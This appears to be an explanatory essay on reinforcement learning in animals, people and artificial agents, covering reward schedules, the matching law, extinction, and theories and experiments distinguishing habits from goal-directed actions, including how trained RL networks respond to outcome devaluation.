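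The two results may be compatible. An animal can only notice that faster responding brings more reward if its own response rate varies. Pérez and colleagues calculated that by the end of training, their rats had experienced almost no correlation between response rate and reward on any schedule. These rats were in much the same position as the rat that always presses its lever and can't tell whether pressing matters. Pérez and colleagues made this calculation after they had the results, so the explanation still needs its own test. An earlier experiment by Phil Reed is consistent with it. Rats on an interval schedule that gave more reward for faster responding pressed about as fast as rats on a ratio schedule, but only when the lever was stiff enough to keep response rates low.

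### The cost of being slow

These explanations concern what animals learn, but we can also ask how fast it would be best to respond. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, model an animal that chooses both an action and its latency τ, the time it takes to perform the action. Acting faster takes more effort, which they write as a cost of C/τ. Acting slowly also has a cost, because the animal could have used the time to earn rewards. If it earns R̄ per unit of time on average, net of effort, this *opportunity cost* is R̄τ. On a ratio schedule, nothing else depends on τ, so the best latency minimises C/τ + R̄τ:

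τ* = √(C / R̄)

If the average reward rate quadruples, the best latency halves. This holds for every action, including ones that earn no food. A hungry rat values pellets more, so its average reward rate is higher, and it should also groom faster to get back to the lever. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats do everything faster.

The model also predicts that rats respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules. Suppose that the effort of pressing 60 times a minute offsets the value of one pellet a minute, and that effort rises with the square of the response rate. On a random ratio of 30, the best rate is 60 presses a minute, which earns two pellets. On an interval schedule that makes two pellets a minute available, the best rate is 18 presses a minute, which still earns 1.8 pellets.

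Perez and colleagues object that the model slows down on interval schedules only because a longer wait raises the chance that the next response is rewarded. The regulated schedule removes this advantage, so the model doesn't explain why their students preferred the ratio dispenser. An agent that fully understood the regulated schedule would respond slowly, but it would have to realise that slowing down now raises the chance of reward for *later* responses.

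Uncontrollable reward should not affect the best speed. If free pellets arrive at rate f whatever the rat does, they raise the average reward rate from R̄ to R̄ + f, which adds fτ to the reward the rat forgoes by taking time τ to act. But the rat also receives fτ in free pellets during that time, so the two amounts cancel. A rat that used its total reward rate to set its speed would act faster when free pellets were added, with no benefit.

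Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals the average reward rate. Rats with depleted dopamine press a lever less, especially on schedules that require many presses per pellet. The evidence in people is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Ulrik Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when average rewards were higher, and this effect was stronger after they took L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports that, in two effort tasks, dopamine's effect on vigor did not depend on how much reward people would miss by responding slowly.

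### Dividing time between two options

When two options are available, an animal has to decide how to divide its responses between them. In 1961, Richard Herrnstein found that pigeons pecking at two keys on interval schedules matched their share of pecks on each key to its share of the food:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses to each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards those responses earned. Rearranging this *matching law* shows that each option the animal uses yields the same reward per response.

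On two random interval schedules, matching is also the best way to divide responses made at random times. Suppose a pigeon pecks 60 times a minute, and food becomes available three times a minute on one key and once a minute on the other. If it pecks only the better key, it gets 2.86 rewards a minute. If it matches, with 45 pecks on the better key and 15 on the other, it gets 3.75, because food that becomes available on the poorer key waits until the pigeon pecks that key.

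In general, the best division makes one *extra* response worth the same on both options, whereas matching makes the *average* response worth the same. On a random interval schedule, the average response earns λ/(λ + B), and an extra one earns the square of that. The two rules therefore agree, because when the averages are equal, so are the gains from an extra response. Guo and Hermundstad show that the rules can disagree when the options replenish in different ways. In their simulations, matching fell furthest short of the best division when food replenished slowly.

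Combining an interval schedule with a ratio schedule also separates the two rules. Take a random interval of 60 seconds and a random ratio of 30, again with 60 responses a minute:

| How the animal divides its responses | Interval | Ratio | Rewards a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the ratio option | 0 | 60 | 2.00 |
| Matches | 29 | 31 | 2.00 |
| Earns as much as possible | 4.5 | 55.5 | 2.67 |

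An animal that matches here gains nothing from having the interval option. Each of its responses yields 1/30 of a reward on average, just as if it used only the ratio option. It would get more rewards by checking the interval option about every 13 seconds and spending the rest of its time on the ratio option. In 1979, Herrnstein and Gene Heyman reported that pigeons on such combinations came closer to matching than to maximising.

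### Why some learning rules match

Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, prove that an algorithm will match if it tries to maximise reward but ignores how its past choices affect what its current choice pays. When an option's average payoff r(a) depends on how often the agent picks it, the gradient of expected reward has two parts:

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a) + Σ π(a) ∇r(a)

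The policy gradient for bandits uses only the first part, because it treats rewards as fixed. That part is zero when all the options in use give the same reward, a condition known as the matching law.

In their example, the chance of reward depends on the current choice and the one before it:

| Previous choice | Chance of reward for option 1 | Chance of reward for option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Option 1** | 0 | 0.2 |
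| **Option 2** | 1 | 0.4 |

Choosing option 1 can give a high immediate reward, but it lowers the reward for the next choice. An agent that picks option 1 at random a quarter of the time averages a reward of 0.45 per choice, the best it can do without remembering its last choice. At that rate, though, option 1 gives 0.75 on average and option 2 only 0.35, so the algorithm picks option 1 more often. This shift continues until it picks option 1 three quarters of the time, when both options give an average of 0.25.

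Including the last choice in the state fixes this, because the agent can then learn to alternate, which earns 0.6. Sakai and Fukai simulated an *actor-critic*, a policy gradient method that uses learned values as its baseline, on a harder task where the last two choices mattered. It found the best policy when its state included both choices, but when the state included only one or neither, it did worse than the best policy possible with that state.

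In the simpler task with no memory, Q-learning didn't match, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value rather than adjusting its choices until payoffs are equal. When it nearly always chose the option with the higher estimate, it eventually picked only option 2, which earns 0.4, more than matching does.

Connections between brain cells might follow a similar rule. Loewenstein and Seung (2006) prove that matching generally results if connections change in proportion to the covariance between reward and neural activity, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The policy gradient is also a covariance, between reward and the score, because the expected score is zero. Uncontrollable reward therefore has no average effect on either rule. Loewenstein and Seung also show that, to maximise reward, the rule has to add up the covariances between current reward and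 *all* past activity, which captures the delayed effects of earlier choices. *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum* (2004) describes algorithms that range from matching to maximising, depending on how much of the past they include.

A covariance rule has to subtract an average, which a brain is unlikely to do perfectly. *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity* (Loewenstein, 2008) shows in a model that small errors in the subtraction greatly change the strengths of connections but have little effect on behaviour. The errors make the model pick the better option slightly less often than matching requires. Animals often show the same deviation, called *undermatching*, though this doesn't prove that their brains use the rule.

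Matching can also be a good choice when an agent has little experience. *Matching provides efficient decisions* found that, in simulations with interval schedules, matching collected 86.7% of the possible reward after sampling the options once. A maximising algorithm needed an average of 29 evaluations to do as well.

### Why occasional reward makes behaviour persist

When reward stops altogether, an animal that used to earn it only some of the time usually keeps responding longer than one that earned it every time. Psychologists call this the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*.

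Simple value learning predicts that, once rewards stop, an agent will persist less with an action that was rewarded occasionally than with one that was always rewarded. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for an action that always gave a reward of 1 takes 22 unrewarded tries to fall below 0.1. The estimate for an action that gave that reward half the time starts at 0.5 and takes only 16. A policy gradient method with a learned baseline instead predicts more persistence after occasional reward, because each unrewarded try lowers the action's logit in proportion to the baseline, which is smaller when rewards were occasional.

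Another explanation is that the change is harder to detect. If every press has earned a pellet, a single failure shows that something has changed. If each press had a 1 in 30 chance of earning one, a run of failures would have to reach 136 presses before its probability under the old schedule fell below 1%. Those presses would have earned only about 4.5 pellets on average, so the rat may persist through many presses without ignoring much evidence.

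In 1962, Herbert Jenkins and John Theios separately tested this explanation, Jenkins with pigeons and Theios with rats. They first rewarded animals only some of the time, then every time, and then not at all. The period of guaranteed reward should have made the final change obvious, but these animals still persisted longer than animals that had always earned reward. So difficulty detecting the change can't be the whole explanation. The animals may also have learned earlier that reward can return after a run of failures. E. J. Capaldi proposed, more specifically, that the memory of an unrewarded try becomes a cue to try again, because trying again has led to reward before.

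Free reward can also make behaviour persist. In 1990, John Nevin and colleagues trained pigeons to peck for food on the same interval schedule under two key colours, and added free food under one of them. The birds pecked more slowly under that colour, but when the food stopped, their pecking declined less than under the other. The detection account predicts the opposite, because the end of a richer supply is easier to notice. Nevin argued that response rate depends on what responding earns, while persistence depends on how much food the animal has received in that situation, earned or free.

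## Do some reward schedules turn actions into habits?

A pigeon that keeps pecking after the food has stopped may still expect food, or it may peck just because the key is lit. Psychologists call behaviour *goal-directed* if it changes when its outcome loses value or no longer depends on the behaviour. A *habit* is behaviour that is triggered by a situation and persists after its outcome has lost value. Someone who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job is acting out of habit, because they no longer want to go there.

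We can't tell a habit from a goal-directed action by counting responses during training, since a rat might press a lever just as fast either way. Researchers have to change the outcome, or how it depends on the action, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### Two tests for habits

The first test is *outcome devaluation*. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early version that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981:

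1. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, either sugar or grain, and got the other kind for free.
2. The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused to eat it.
3. The lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

Rats that had come to dislike the pellets they used to earn pressed the lever less than rats that had come to dislike the free pellets. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

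The lever must produce nothing in the last step, because if a press still delivered a disgusting pellet, even a rat acting from habit would soon learn to stop. Without pellets, a rat can adjust only if it remembers which food the lever used to produce and no longer wants that food. Instead of making the animal ill, many experimenters let it eat its fill of one food just before the test.

The other test is *contingency degradation*, which keeps the food as attractive as before but also delivers it without the action. In a 1998 experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, each press had a 5% chance of producing food. The experimenters then added a 5% chance of free food in every second without a press. For a rat that presses at most once a second, this reduces ΔP from 0.05 to zero, so a goal-directed rat should press less often.

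However, a rat that gets more food also spends more time eating and has less time to press. Balleine and Dickinson therefore gave some rats free food that differed from the food they earned by pressing. These rats could still get more of the earned food by pressing, and they pressed more than rats whose free and earned foods were the same. A harsher version of the test, called *omission*, makes ΔP negative by having each press cancel or delay food that would otherwise arrive.

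The two tests can give different results. Rats with certain kinds of brain damage fail to respond to degradation but still respond to devaluation. Both tests also classify behavior as a habit when it doesn't change, so an experiment with too few animals, or one that fails to put them off the food, can produce what looks like a habit.

### Ratio training, interval training and practice

The first attempts to show devaluation in lever-pressing rats, in the 1970s, all failed. They used interval schedules, whereas Adams and Dickinson succeeded with a ratio schedule.

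In 1983, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams compared ratio and interval schedules directly. They first matched the chance that a press would produce a pellet, by setting each ratio rat's schedule from the results of an interval rat. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats. They then matched the number of pellets per minute and got the same result. In this second comparison, the ratio rats pressed faster for the same number of pellets, so each press was less likely to produce one. Neither a better chance per press nor more frequent food can therefore explain why the ratio rats stayed goal-directed.

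Other laboratories have replicated the difference many times. Perez and Dickinson cite an experiment with mice, *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* (2012), as one replication. They also cite an experiment by Phil Reed in which people made investments by pressing a key. The participants rated the key as a stronger cause of the outcome on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when the chance or the frequency of the outcome was the same.

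But when researchers trained mice on matched ratio and interval schedules at different levels of food restriction, the level of restriction predicted sensitivity to devaluation better than the type of schedule did.

The amount of training doesn't reliably predict whether an action becomes a habit either. In 1982, Adams reported that rats became insensitive to devaluation after long training on ratio schedules, and several later experiments also found that extended training produces habits. But Garr and colleagues reported in 2021 that rats remained goal-directed after long ratio training, and in a 2010 experiment rats were still sensitive to devaluation after 20 sessions on an interval schedule. A good theory has to explain why the same amount of training produces habits only some of the time.

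### A theory based on correlation

Perez and Dickinson propose that two systems drive behaviour at the same time. The goal-directed system tracks the correlation between how much the animal responds and how much reward it gets. The habit system strengthens a response whenever a reward immediately follows it.

In their model, the animal remembers the last 400 seconds as 20 samples of 20 seconds each. If *b* is the number of responses in a sample and *r* is the number of rewards, the animal computes

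correlation = cov(b, r) / (s_b s_r)

where cov is the covariance and s_b and s_r are standard deviations. Suppose a rat makes 5, 10, 15 and 20 presses in four successive samples. If every fifth press earns a pellet, it gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets, and the correlation is 1. On an interval schedule it might get 2, 3, 3 and 2 pellets, for a correlation of zero. The strength of the goal-directed system, *g*, is a mix of the latest correlation and the average of earlier ones.

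Habit strength, *h*, changes with each response:

h ← h + α₊(1 − g − h) after a rewarded response

h ← h − α₋(g + h) after an unrewarded one

The rate α₊ is larger than α₋, because otherwise the many unrewarded presses on a typical schedule would wipe out the habit. The probability of responding then rises with

I × g + h

where *I* is 1 if the animal wants the reward and 0 if it doesn't. Devaluation therefore removes the contribution of *g* and leaves *h* untouched.

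Perez and Dickinson add the two strengths because, in the 1983 experiment, the ratio rats pressed about as often as the interval rats after devaluation. Each press had been equally likely to be rewarded in both groups, so their habits should have been equally strong, and the extra pressing by the ratio rats must have come from the goal-directed system. In simulations of this experiment, *g* reached about 0.4 by the third session of ratio training and stayed close to zero with interval training.

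The theory also explains how practice could produce a habit even on a ratio schedule. As an animal settles into a steady rhythm, it has less variation in its own behaviour from which to detect a correlation. If each press pays with probability *p*, and the number of presses per sample has mean μ and variance *v*, the correlation is

√( pv / (pv + (1 − p)μ) )

A rat on a random-ratio 20 schedule, where each press has a 1 in 20 chance of producing food, might average 10 presses per sample. If the number of presses has a standard deviation of 5, its correlation with the number of rewards is about 0.34. If the standard deviation falls to 1, the correlation falls to about 0.07. Each press is still just as likely to produce food, but the rat has much less evidence that pressing faster brings more food.

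A choice between two levers should prevent this, because switching back and forth keeps the rate of pressing on each lever uneven. Kosaki and Dickinson tested the idea in 2010. One group of rats could press two levers for two different foods, each on an interval schedule. Another group had one lever and got the second food without having to press for it. After 20 sessions, devaluation reduced pressing in the group with two levers but not in the group with one. It still did so when the rats trained with two levers were tested with only one, so the difference came from the training.

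This experiment is also evidence against the idea that interval schedules produce habits because they reward pausing. Both groups had the same kind of interval schedule, but only one formed a habit.

More surprisingly, the model predicts that a rat that has stopped pressing a lever because the rewards ended should still know what the lever used to produce. Once the memory contains no rewards, the animal can't compute a correlation, so *g* stays where it was. Responding dies out only because *h* becomes negative and cancels it. Robert Rescorla had found this in 1993. He trained rats on two responses for two foods, then stopped rewarding one of the responses and later revived it with a third food. Devaluing the revived response's original food reduced that response as much as devaluation reduced a response whose rewards had never stopped.

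The theory implies that degrading the contingency should make behaviour less sensitive to devaluation. Apparently nobody had tested this when Perez and Dickinson wrote, but Crimmins and colleagues have since. They trained rats to push a lever in two directions for two different rewards, then made one of the rewards equally likely with and without its action. The rats performed that action less often, and devaluation affected it less than the other action. The theory predicted this correctly, but so would any theory in which animals learn what their actions cause.

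### Random and fixed intervals

A harder test of the correlation theory compares schedules that relate reward to response rate in the same way overall. In *Instrumental uncertainty as a determinant of behavior under interval schedules of reinforcement*, DeRusso and colleagues (2010) trained three groups of mice on schedules that made a pellet available once a minute on average. For one group, a pellet became available every 60 seconds. For the second, there was a 50% chance of one becoming available every 30 seconds, and for the third, a 10% chance every 6 seconds. The groups pressed at similar average rates and earned similar amounts of food.

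After two sessions on these schedules, all three groups pressed less when they were full of the pellets. After four more sessions, only the fixed-interval mice still did. In an omission test, where each press delayed the next free pellet, the fixed-interval mice also reduced their pressing more than the mice on the most random schedule did.

Both sides of the debate cite this experiment. On a fixed interval, an animal pauses after each reward and presses faster as the next one approaches. Perez and Dickinson argue that this uneven pressing maintains a correlation between responses and rewards, while steady pressing on a random interval doesn't. DeRusso and colleagues measured the correlation and found no significant difference between the groups, so they concluded that the correlation wasn't responsible.

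The measurement doesn't settle the disagreement, because it used a different timescale from the theory. DeRusso and colleagues divided each minute into 300 bins of 0.2 seconds and checked whether presses and pellets tended to fall in the same bins. The theory compares totals over samples of about 20 seconds. Pressing and reward could rise and fall together over 20 seconds even if presses and pellets didn't tend to fall in the same 0.2-second bins.

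The researchers' own explanation is *contiguity*, meaning how soon a reward follows a press. Rewards followed presses sooner, on average, in the fixed-interval group. Some of this difference comes from the schedule itself. If a mouse presses at a steady rate and gets a pellet every 60 seconds, the average wait from a press to the next pellet is 30 seconds. If pellets come at random, once a minute on average, the average wait is 60 seconds, because the time since the last pellet doesn't help predict when the next one will come. Mice on a fixed interval shorten the wait further by pressing mostly near the end of the interval.

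Contiguity has nearly opposite roles in the two accounts. Perez and Dickinson argue that a pellet arriving right after a press builds the habit, while DeRusso and colleagues argue that many presses long before the next pellet weaken the animal's knowledge of what pressing does. The two sets of measurements are compatible, since every pellet on all three schedules immediately followed a press, but the schedules differed in how many other presses came well before it.

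In 2020, Garr and colleagues also argued against correlation and for contiguity. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) summarizes what appears to be that work. After moderate training, rats were sensitive to devaluation on a random interval schedule of 15 seconds but not on one of 45 seconds. After longer training, they were sensitive on the 45-second schedule too. This reverses the usual account, in which actions start out goal-directed and become habits with practice. The proposed explanation is that animals take longer to learn what an action does when reward follows it less closely, so a response can fail the devaluation test because the animal hasn't yet learned the connection, rather than because practice has made the response a habit.

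Hu and colleagues ran their own experiments with rats that had two levers, one at a time, in alternating periods. In the first two experiments, each lever produced a different food, and the researchers varied both how often food became available and how much the rats earned in total:

| Average interval | Rewards earned in training | Did devaluation reduce pressing? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,400 | No |
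| 90 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 15 seconds | 470 | Yes |
| 90 seconds | 1,400 | Yes |

The rats appeared to form a habit only when rewards were frequent and the total reward was large. But each group had just 12 rats, and the difference between the first two rows was not significant (p = 0.09). The evidence for the habit is that devaluation had a significant effect in one group but not in the other, which is weaker evidence than showing that the effects differ.

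In a third experiment, both levers produced the same pellets, but one lever did so every 15 seconds on average and the other every 90 seconds. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing on both levers. With or without devaluation, the rats pressed the 15-second lever at a higher proportion of their earlier rate than the 90-second lever. This resembles Nevin's finding that pigeons persisted longer where food had been more plentiful.

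These results are hard to explain with the present form of the correlation theory, which attributes the effect of choice to frequent switching between levers within a memory of a few minutes. Some of the rats had the same lever for around 24 minutes at a time, so a 400-second memory would usually include only one lever. Hu and colleagues conclude that the memory assumed in the theory needs to be longer. The third experiment also conflicts with a 2004 result by Peter Holland, in which rats with two levers for the same food did form habits. Holland's levers had identical schedules, which may have made it harder for the rats to tell them apart.

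### Predictable reward and attention

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) proposes that an action becomes a habit when the animal stops paying attention to it. Attention fades as reward becomes predictable, because the animal has nothing left to learn.

Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press a lever during a 30-second tone. Food became available at random, every 30 seconds on average, and only while the tone was on. Even after 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewarded presses, the rats were still sensitive to devaluation. In experiments without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses had been enough to produce a habit.

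About half of the tones ended without food, because the random wait was often longer than the tone. The researchers therefore compared rats that could earn food in every tone with rats that earned it in only half of them, giving both groups the same total number of rewards. The rats that always had a chance to earn food formed a habit, and the others stayed goal-directed. The result was the same with a much shorter tone of 6 seconds.

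The correlation between responses and rewards doesn't explain this difference well. Both groups pressed during the tone and rarely outside it, and food came only during the tone, so responses and rewards should have risen and fallen together in both groups. If anything, the correlation should have been stronger in the rats that earned food in every tone, which were the ones that formed the habit.

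Bouton's experiments tested a different kind of uncertainty from those of DeRusso and colleagues, which may explain why their results also seem to conflict. Bouton varied *whether* a tone would lead to reward, and this uncertainty prevented habits. DeRusso and colleagues varied *when* the next reward would become available to mice on interval schedules, and this uncertainty seemed to produce habits. An animal on a fixed interval has a reason to keep track of time, which might keep its attention on the task. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* (2020) supports this idea. An animal on a random interval can do little except keep pressing, so it has less to attend to.

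The attention account also has an exception. When the cue was the arrival of the lever itself, rats formed a habit whether food followed every time or only half the time. Bouton suggests that missing rewards may have less effect on a more noticeable cue, but acknowledges that the difference isn't fully understood.

Bouton also objects that the correlation model treats the loss of goal-directed control as permanent. In his laboratory's experiments, unexpected food or a move to a different box could make a habit goal-directed again, so the rats must have still known what the lever produced while they were acting from habit.

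### When reward comes late

In the correlation theory, a delay between a response and its reward can put the reward in a later sample than the response. With 20-second samples and a 16-second delay, the two fall in the same sample only if the response occurs in the sample's first 4 seconds.

Urcelay and Jonkman found that delaying food by 20 seconds made rats insensitive to devaluation. Weakening the rats' association between the box and the food restored their sensitivity. This suggests that the rats had come to treat the box, rather than the lever, as the source of the food.

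Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, looked for the same effect in 290 people across three experiments. Participants played stockbrokers who bought shares in two fictitious companies, each with its own key. In one city, a message confirmed each purchase immediately, and in another it came 5 seconds later. Participants then learned that one company had crashed and the other was doing well, and kept trading without any messages. Someone who knew which key bought which company's shares should have stopped pressing the crashed company's key.

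People pressed more slowly in the city with a delay in all three experiments. They also remembered less about which key bought which company, averaging 0.96 correct answers out of 2, compared with 1.24 for the city without a delay.

The evidence on goal-directed control is weaker. The crucial question is whether news of the crash changed behaviour more in the city without a delay. This interaction between the news and the delay was not significant in any experiment's planned analysis (p = 0.062, 0.151 and 0.098). It was significant when Perez and Urcelay pooled all the data (p = 0.018), but the effect was small (η² = 0.02). In the pooled data, people favoured the healthier company in the city without a delay and showed no detectable preference in the other city.

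The third experiment is the most informative, because Perez and Urcelay registered its analysis in advance. They recruited 198 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the first two experiments suggested. They found no significant effect, so the true effect is probably smaller than that. They did detect it in the first and third experiments with a different statistical model, but they chose that model after seeing the data.

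It is also unclear how the delay would have its effect. People who remembered the keys better weren't detectably more sensitive to the crash. A 5-second delay leaves time for several more presses before the message appears, so participants may have confused the two keys. Perez and Urcelay prefer the correlation theory, but a 5-second delay would move only about a quarter of the messages out of a 20-second sample.

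### Why habits are hard to find in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits with practice, much as rats do. Participants pressed keys for two snacks on an interval schedule and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

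Three later groups tried to repeat this and failed. One group, de Wit and colleagues (2018), reported five failures to produce habits with several kinds of task in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In one avoidance experiment, some participants repeated the behaviour eight or 16 times as often as others, with no measurable effect on their flexibility.

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the contingency instead of the outcome in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. In three preregistered experiments, participants saw a shape on a screen and could press a key once a second to win coins. During training, pressing won 60% of the time and waiting never won, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still won 60% of the time but waiting won 90%, so ΔP was −0.3 and pressing lowered the chance of winning.

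Each participant practised with one shape far more than with another. In the first experiment, for example, there were 24 two-minute blocks of training with one shape and 6 with the other. During training, people pressed in about 90% of the seconds. If practice produces habits, they should have found it harder to stop pressing for the shape they had practised more. Here is how often they pressed during the test:

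| Participants | Less practised shape | More practised shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 38% |
| 57 | 63% | 62% |
| 147 | 38% | 40% |

The extra practice made almost no difference. In the first experiment, an unplanned comparison of each person's first test had shown a possible effect, but the effect disappeared in the third experiment, which was made larger to check for it.

Many people kept pressing during the test, but this may not have been habit. Those who pressed most also tended to believe that pressing still helped, so they may have been trying to get the coins under a mistaken belief. Molinero and colleagues apply similar reasoning to earlier studies that lowered ΔP without making it negative. If pressing has no downside and still helps slightly, a person who wants the reward should keep pressing as fast as before.

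A mistaken assumption about the reward can cause the same confusion in a devaluation test. Two of the groups that failed to repeat Tricomi's result found that most participants didn't change their behaviour after devaluation, even with only one day of training. They concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that extra practice adds little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that many of these participants still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat what they earned, so they could have been saving it for later, or they might have stopped eating before they were full.

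To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds, both worth money. After training, participants learned that gold would now cost them money. As before, three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one. But this time a statistical analysis put 71 of the 107 participants in a group that clearly adjusted to the change, and the others mostly adjusted a little. The group that clearly adjusted included 40 of the 52 people who trained for three days and 31 of the 55 who trained for one, the opposite of what we would expect if more training produced habits.

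People who rated the gold as less pleasant than the diamonds after the change also tended to adjust more. The same relationship appeared in data from the two earlier snack studies. The correlations were only 0.20, 0.28 and 0.32, so weak devaluation accounts for some of the apparent habits but doesn't explain most of the variation between people. The ratings are an imperfect measure of what people wanted, which could make the relationship look weaker than it is. But the prospect of losing money may have made participants concentrate harder than a snack they didn't want would have. If so, some could have had a habit and suppressed it.

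Experiments with time pressure suggest that people do form habits and can usually override them. Hardwick and colleagues gave participants extensive practice at pressing particular keys for particular pictures, then changed some of the pairings. When people had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, they often made the old response, but with more time they didn't. Luque and colleagues found that three days of practice made it harder for people to switch to a different response when they had half a second to respond, but not when they had four seconds.

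The type of response may also matter. Du and Haith found that people can easily control whether to respond at all, even after a lot of practice. Molinero and colleagues point out that their test only required people to hold back a press, which may be the kind of behaviour least likely to reveal a habit.

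## Do trained artificial agents act from habit or pursue reward?

Researchers can switch off an artificial agent's learning, copy the agent exactly and trace how it chooses its actions, which they can't do with a rat. For some agents, they can work out the result of a devaluation test without running it.

### Learning with and without a model

*Model-free* learning keeps a summary of how well each action has paid, without recording what the action leads to. Q-learning does this with its estimates, and policy gradient methods do it with action probabilities. *Model-based* learning records which outcomes follow each action and what each outcome is worth, and combines the two when the agent has to choose:

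Q(a) = Σ P(o | a) u(o)

P(o | a) is the probability of outcome *o* after action *a*, and u(o) is what that outcome is worth to the agent now.

Suppose a rat gets a pellet 80% of the time when it presses a lever, and the pellet's value, u, is 1. Model-based and model-free learners would both value pressing at 0.8. If the rat then starts to find the pellets disgusting, u might drop to −1, and the model-based value of pressing becomes −0.8 before the rat touches the lever again. The model-free estimate stays at 0.8, because only further presses can change it.

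In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that goal-directed actions come from a model-based system in the brain and habits from a model-free one. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that they placed the model-based system in the prefrontal cortex and the model-free system in part of the striatum. In their theory, the system with the more certain predictions controls behaviour. The model-based system dominates early on because it makes better use of limited experience. With practice, habit takes over because the model-free estimates become accurate, while planning still involves error-prone calculation.

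### Habits without stored values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig disputed the model-free half of this proposal in 2019. In their theory, habits grow through repetition alone. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) cites it as a reason not to equate habits with model-free learning. Each time the agent acts in some situation, the habit strength H of the chosen action *a* rises and that of every other action *b* falls:

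H(a) ← H(a) + α(1 − H(a))

H(b) ← H(b) − αH(b)

These rules do not include reward. It affects habits only indirectly, because the goal-directed system repeatedly chooses rewarded actions. If an agent had only this habit system and picked each action with probability H, the average change in H would be zero, and its habits would drift at random. A policy gradient agent drifts in the same way when every action gives the same reward.

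An ordinary devaluation test can't distinguish the two theories, since both predict that a rat with a habit will keep pressing. Their predictions differ when one action has earned more reward per press but another has been repeated more. Suppose a rat presses a left lever 300 times for pellets worth 1 and a right lever 100 times for sugar water worth 2. The experimenters mix the presses in random order by blocking one lever at a time. They then make both foods repulsive, unblock both levers and deliver no food.

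| What controls the rat | Left lever | Right lever | What the rat does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based values | below 0 | below 0 | Presses neither |
| Model-free values | about 1 | about 2 | Presses the right lever |
| Repetition | about 0.75 | about 0.25 | Presses the left lever |

The theories also differ on the effect of each press without food. It lowers a stored value in the first theory, but in the second it strengthens the habit, because the habit depends on repetition. If the second theory is right, something other than the habit system has to stop the rat from pressing.

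### Devaluing a network's reward

A trained policy network computes the probability of each action from its weights and its current input. If learning is off, a change in the reward alters neither, so the network acts exactly as before. Any devaluation test would therefore classify it as habitual, whatever algorithm or schedule its designers had used.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because rats in a devaluation experiment learn that the food has changed when they fall ill, whereas the network has learned nothing about the change. A fair comparison has to give the agent this information somehow.

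The can-collecting robot finds three cans per step by searching and gets one by waiting. Suppose its owner no longer wants cans. A robot that uses Q-learning and continues to learn, with a step size of 0.1, needs 11 worthless searches before its estimate for searching falls below 1, its estimate for waiting. A robot that plans can stop searching at the next step if someone changes the worth of a can in its calculations from 1 to 0. Otherwise, it will keep planning searches for cans.

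A network can also adapt without any change to its weights if its input contains information about changed rewards and training has taught it to use that information. For example, a network that sees its own recent rewards can train on thousands of two-lever tasks in which the better lever changes from time to time. It can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and it will still do so once its weights are frozen. Even a model-free training algorithm can therefore produce a network that tracks which lever is better.

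"Model-free" describes how training changes the weights, so the trained network may still plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers edited a puzzle-solving agent's internal activity at squares along a longer route than the one it would normally take. Edits of moderate strength worked best and could make the agent follow the longer route, which suggests that the network represents a planned route and acts on it. Such an agent can change its route and still head for a target that has lost its value.

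### Agents built with both kinds of control

Some researchers have deliberately built habits and goals into a single agent. The network that Han, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Habits and Goals in Synergy* chooses actions using an internal variable *z*, a pair of numbers that they call the agent's intention. For a habitual action, the agent draws *z* at random from a fixed distribution, the *prior*, which contains no information about any goal. For a goal-directed action, it searches for a *z* that it predicts will lead to a target observation, such as the view from a particular place. The network's weights stay fixed during this search.

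Both kinds of intention pass through the same policy network, so the agent can plan with skills it acquired as habits. Training minimises the sum of errors in predicting observations, an ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and the divergence between the informed distribution of *z* and the prior. The last term keeps habitual and goal-directed behaviour similar.

In this framework, reward shapes the agent's habits, while a goal is a state of the world that someone specifies. After training, a user could redirect the agent by giving it a new goal, but its habitual mode would not change. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the framework reproduced key findings from neuroscience in simple T-shaped mazes, but that nobody had compared it with leading machine learning methods.

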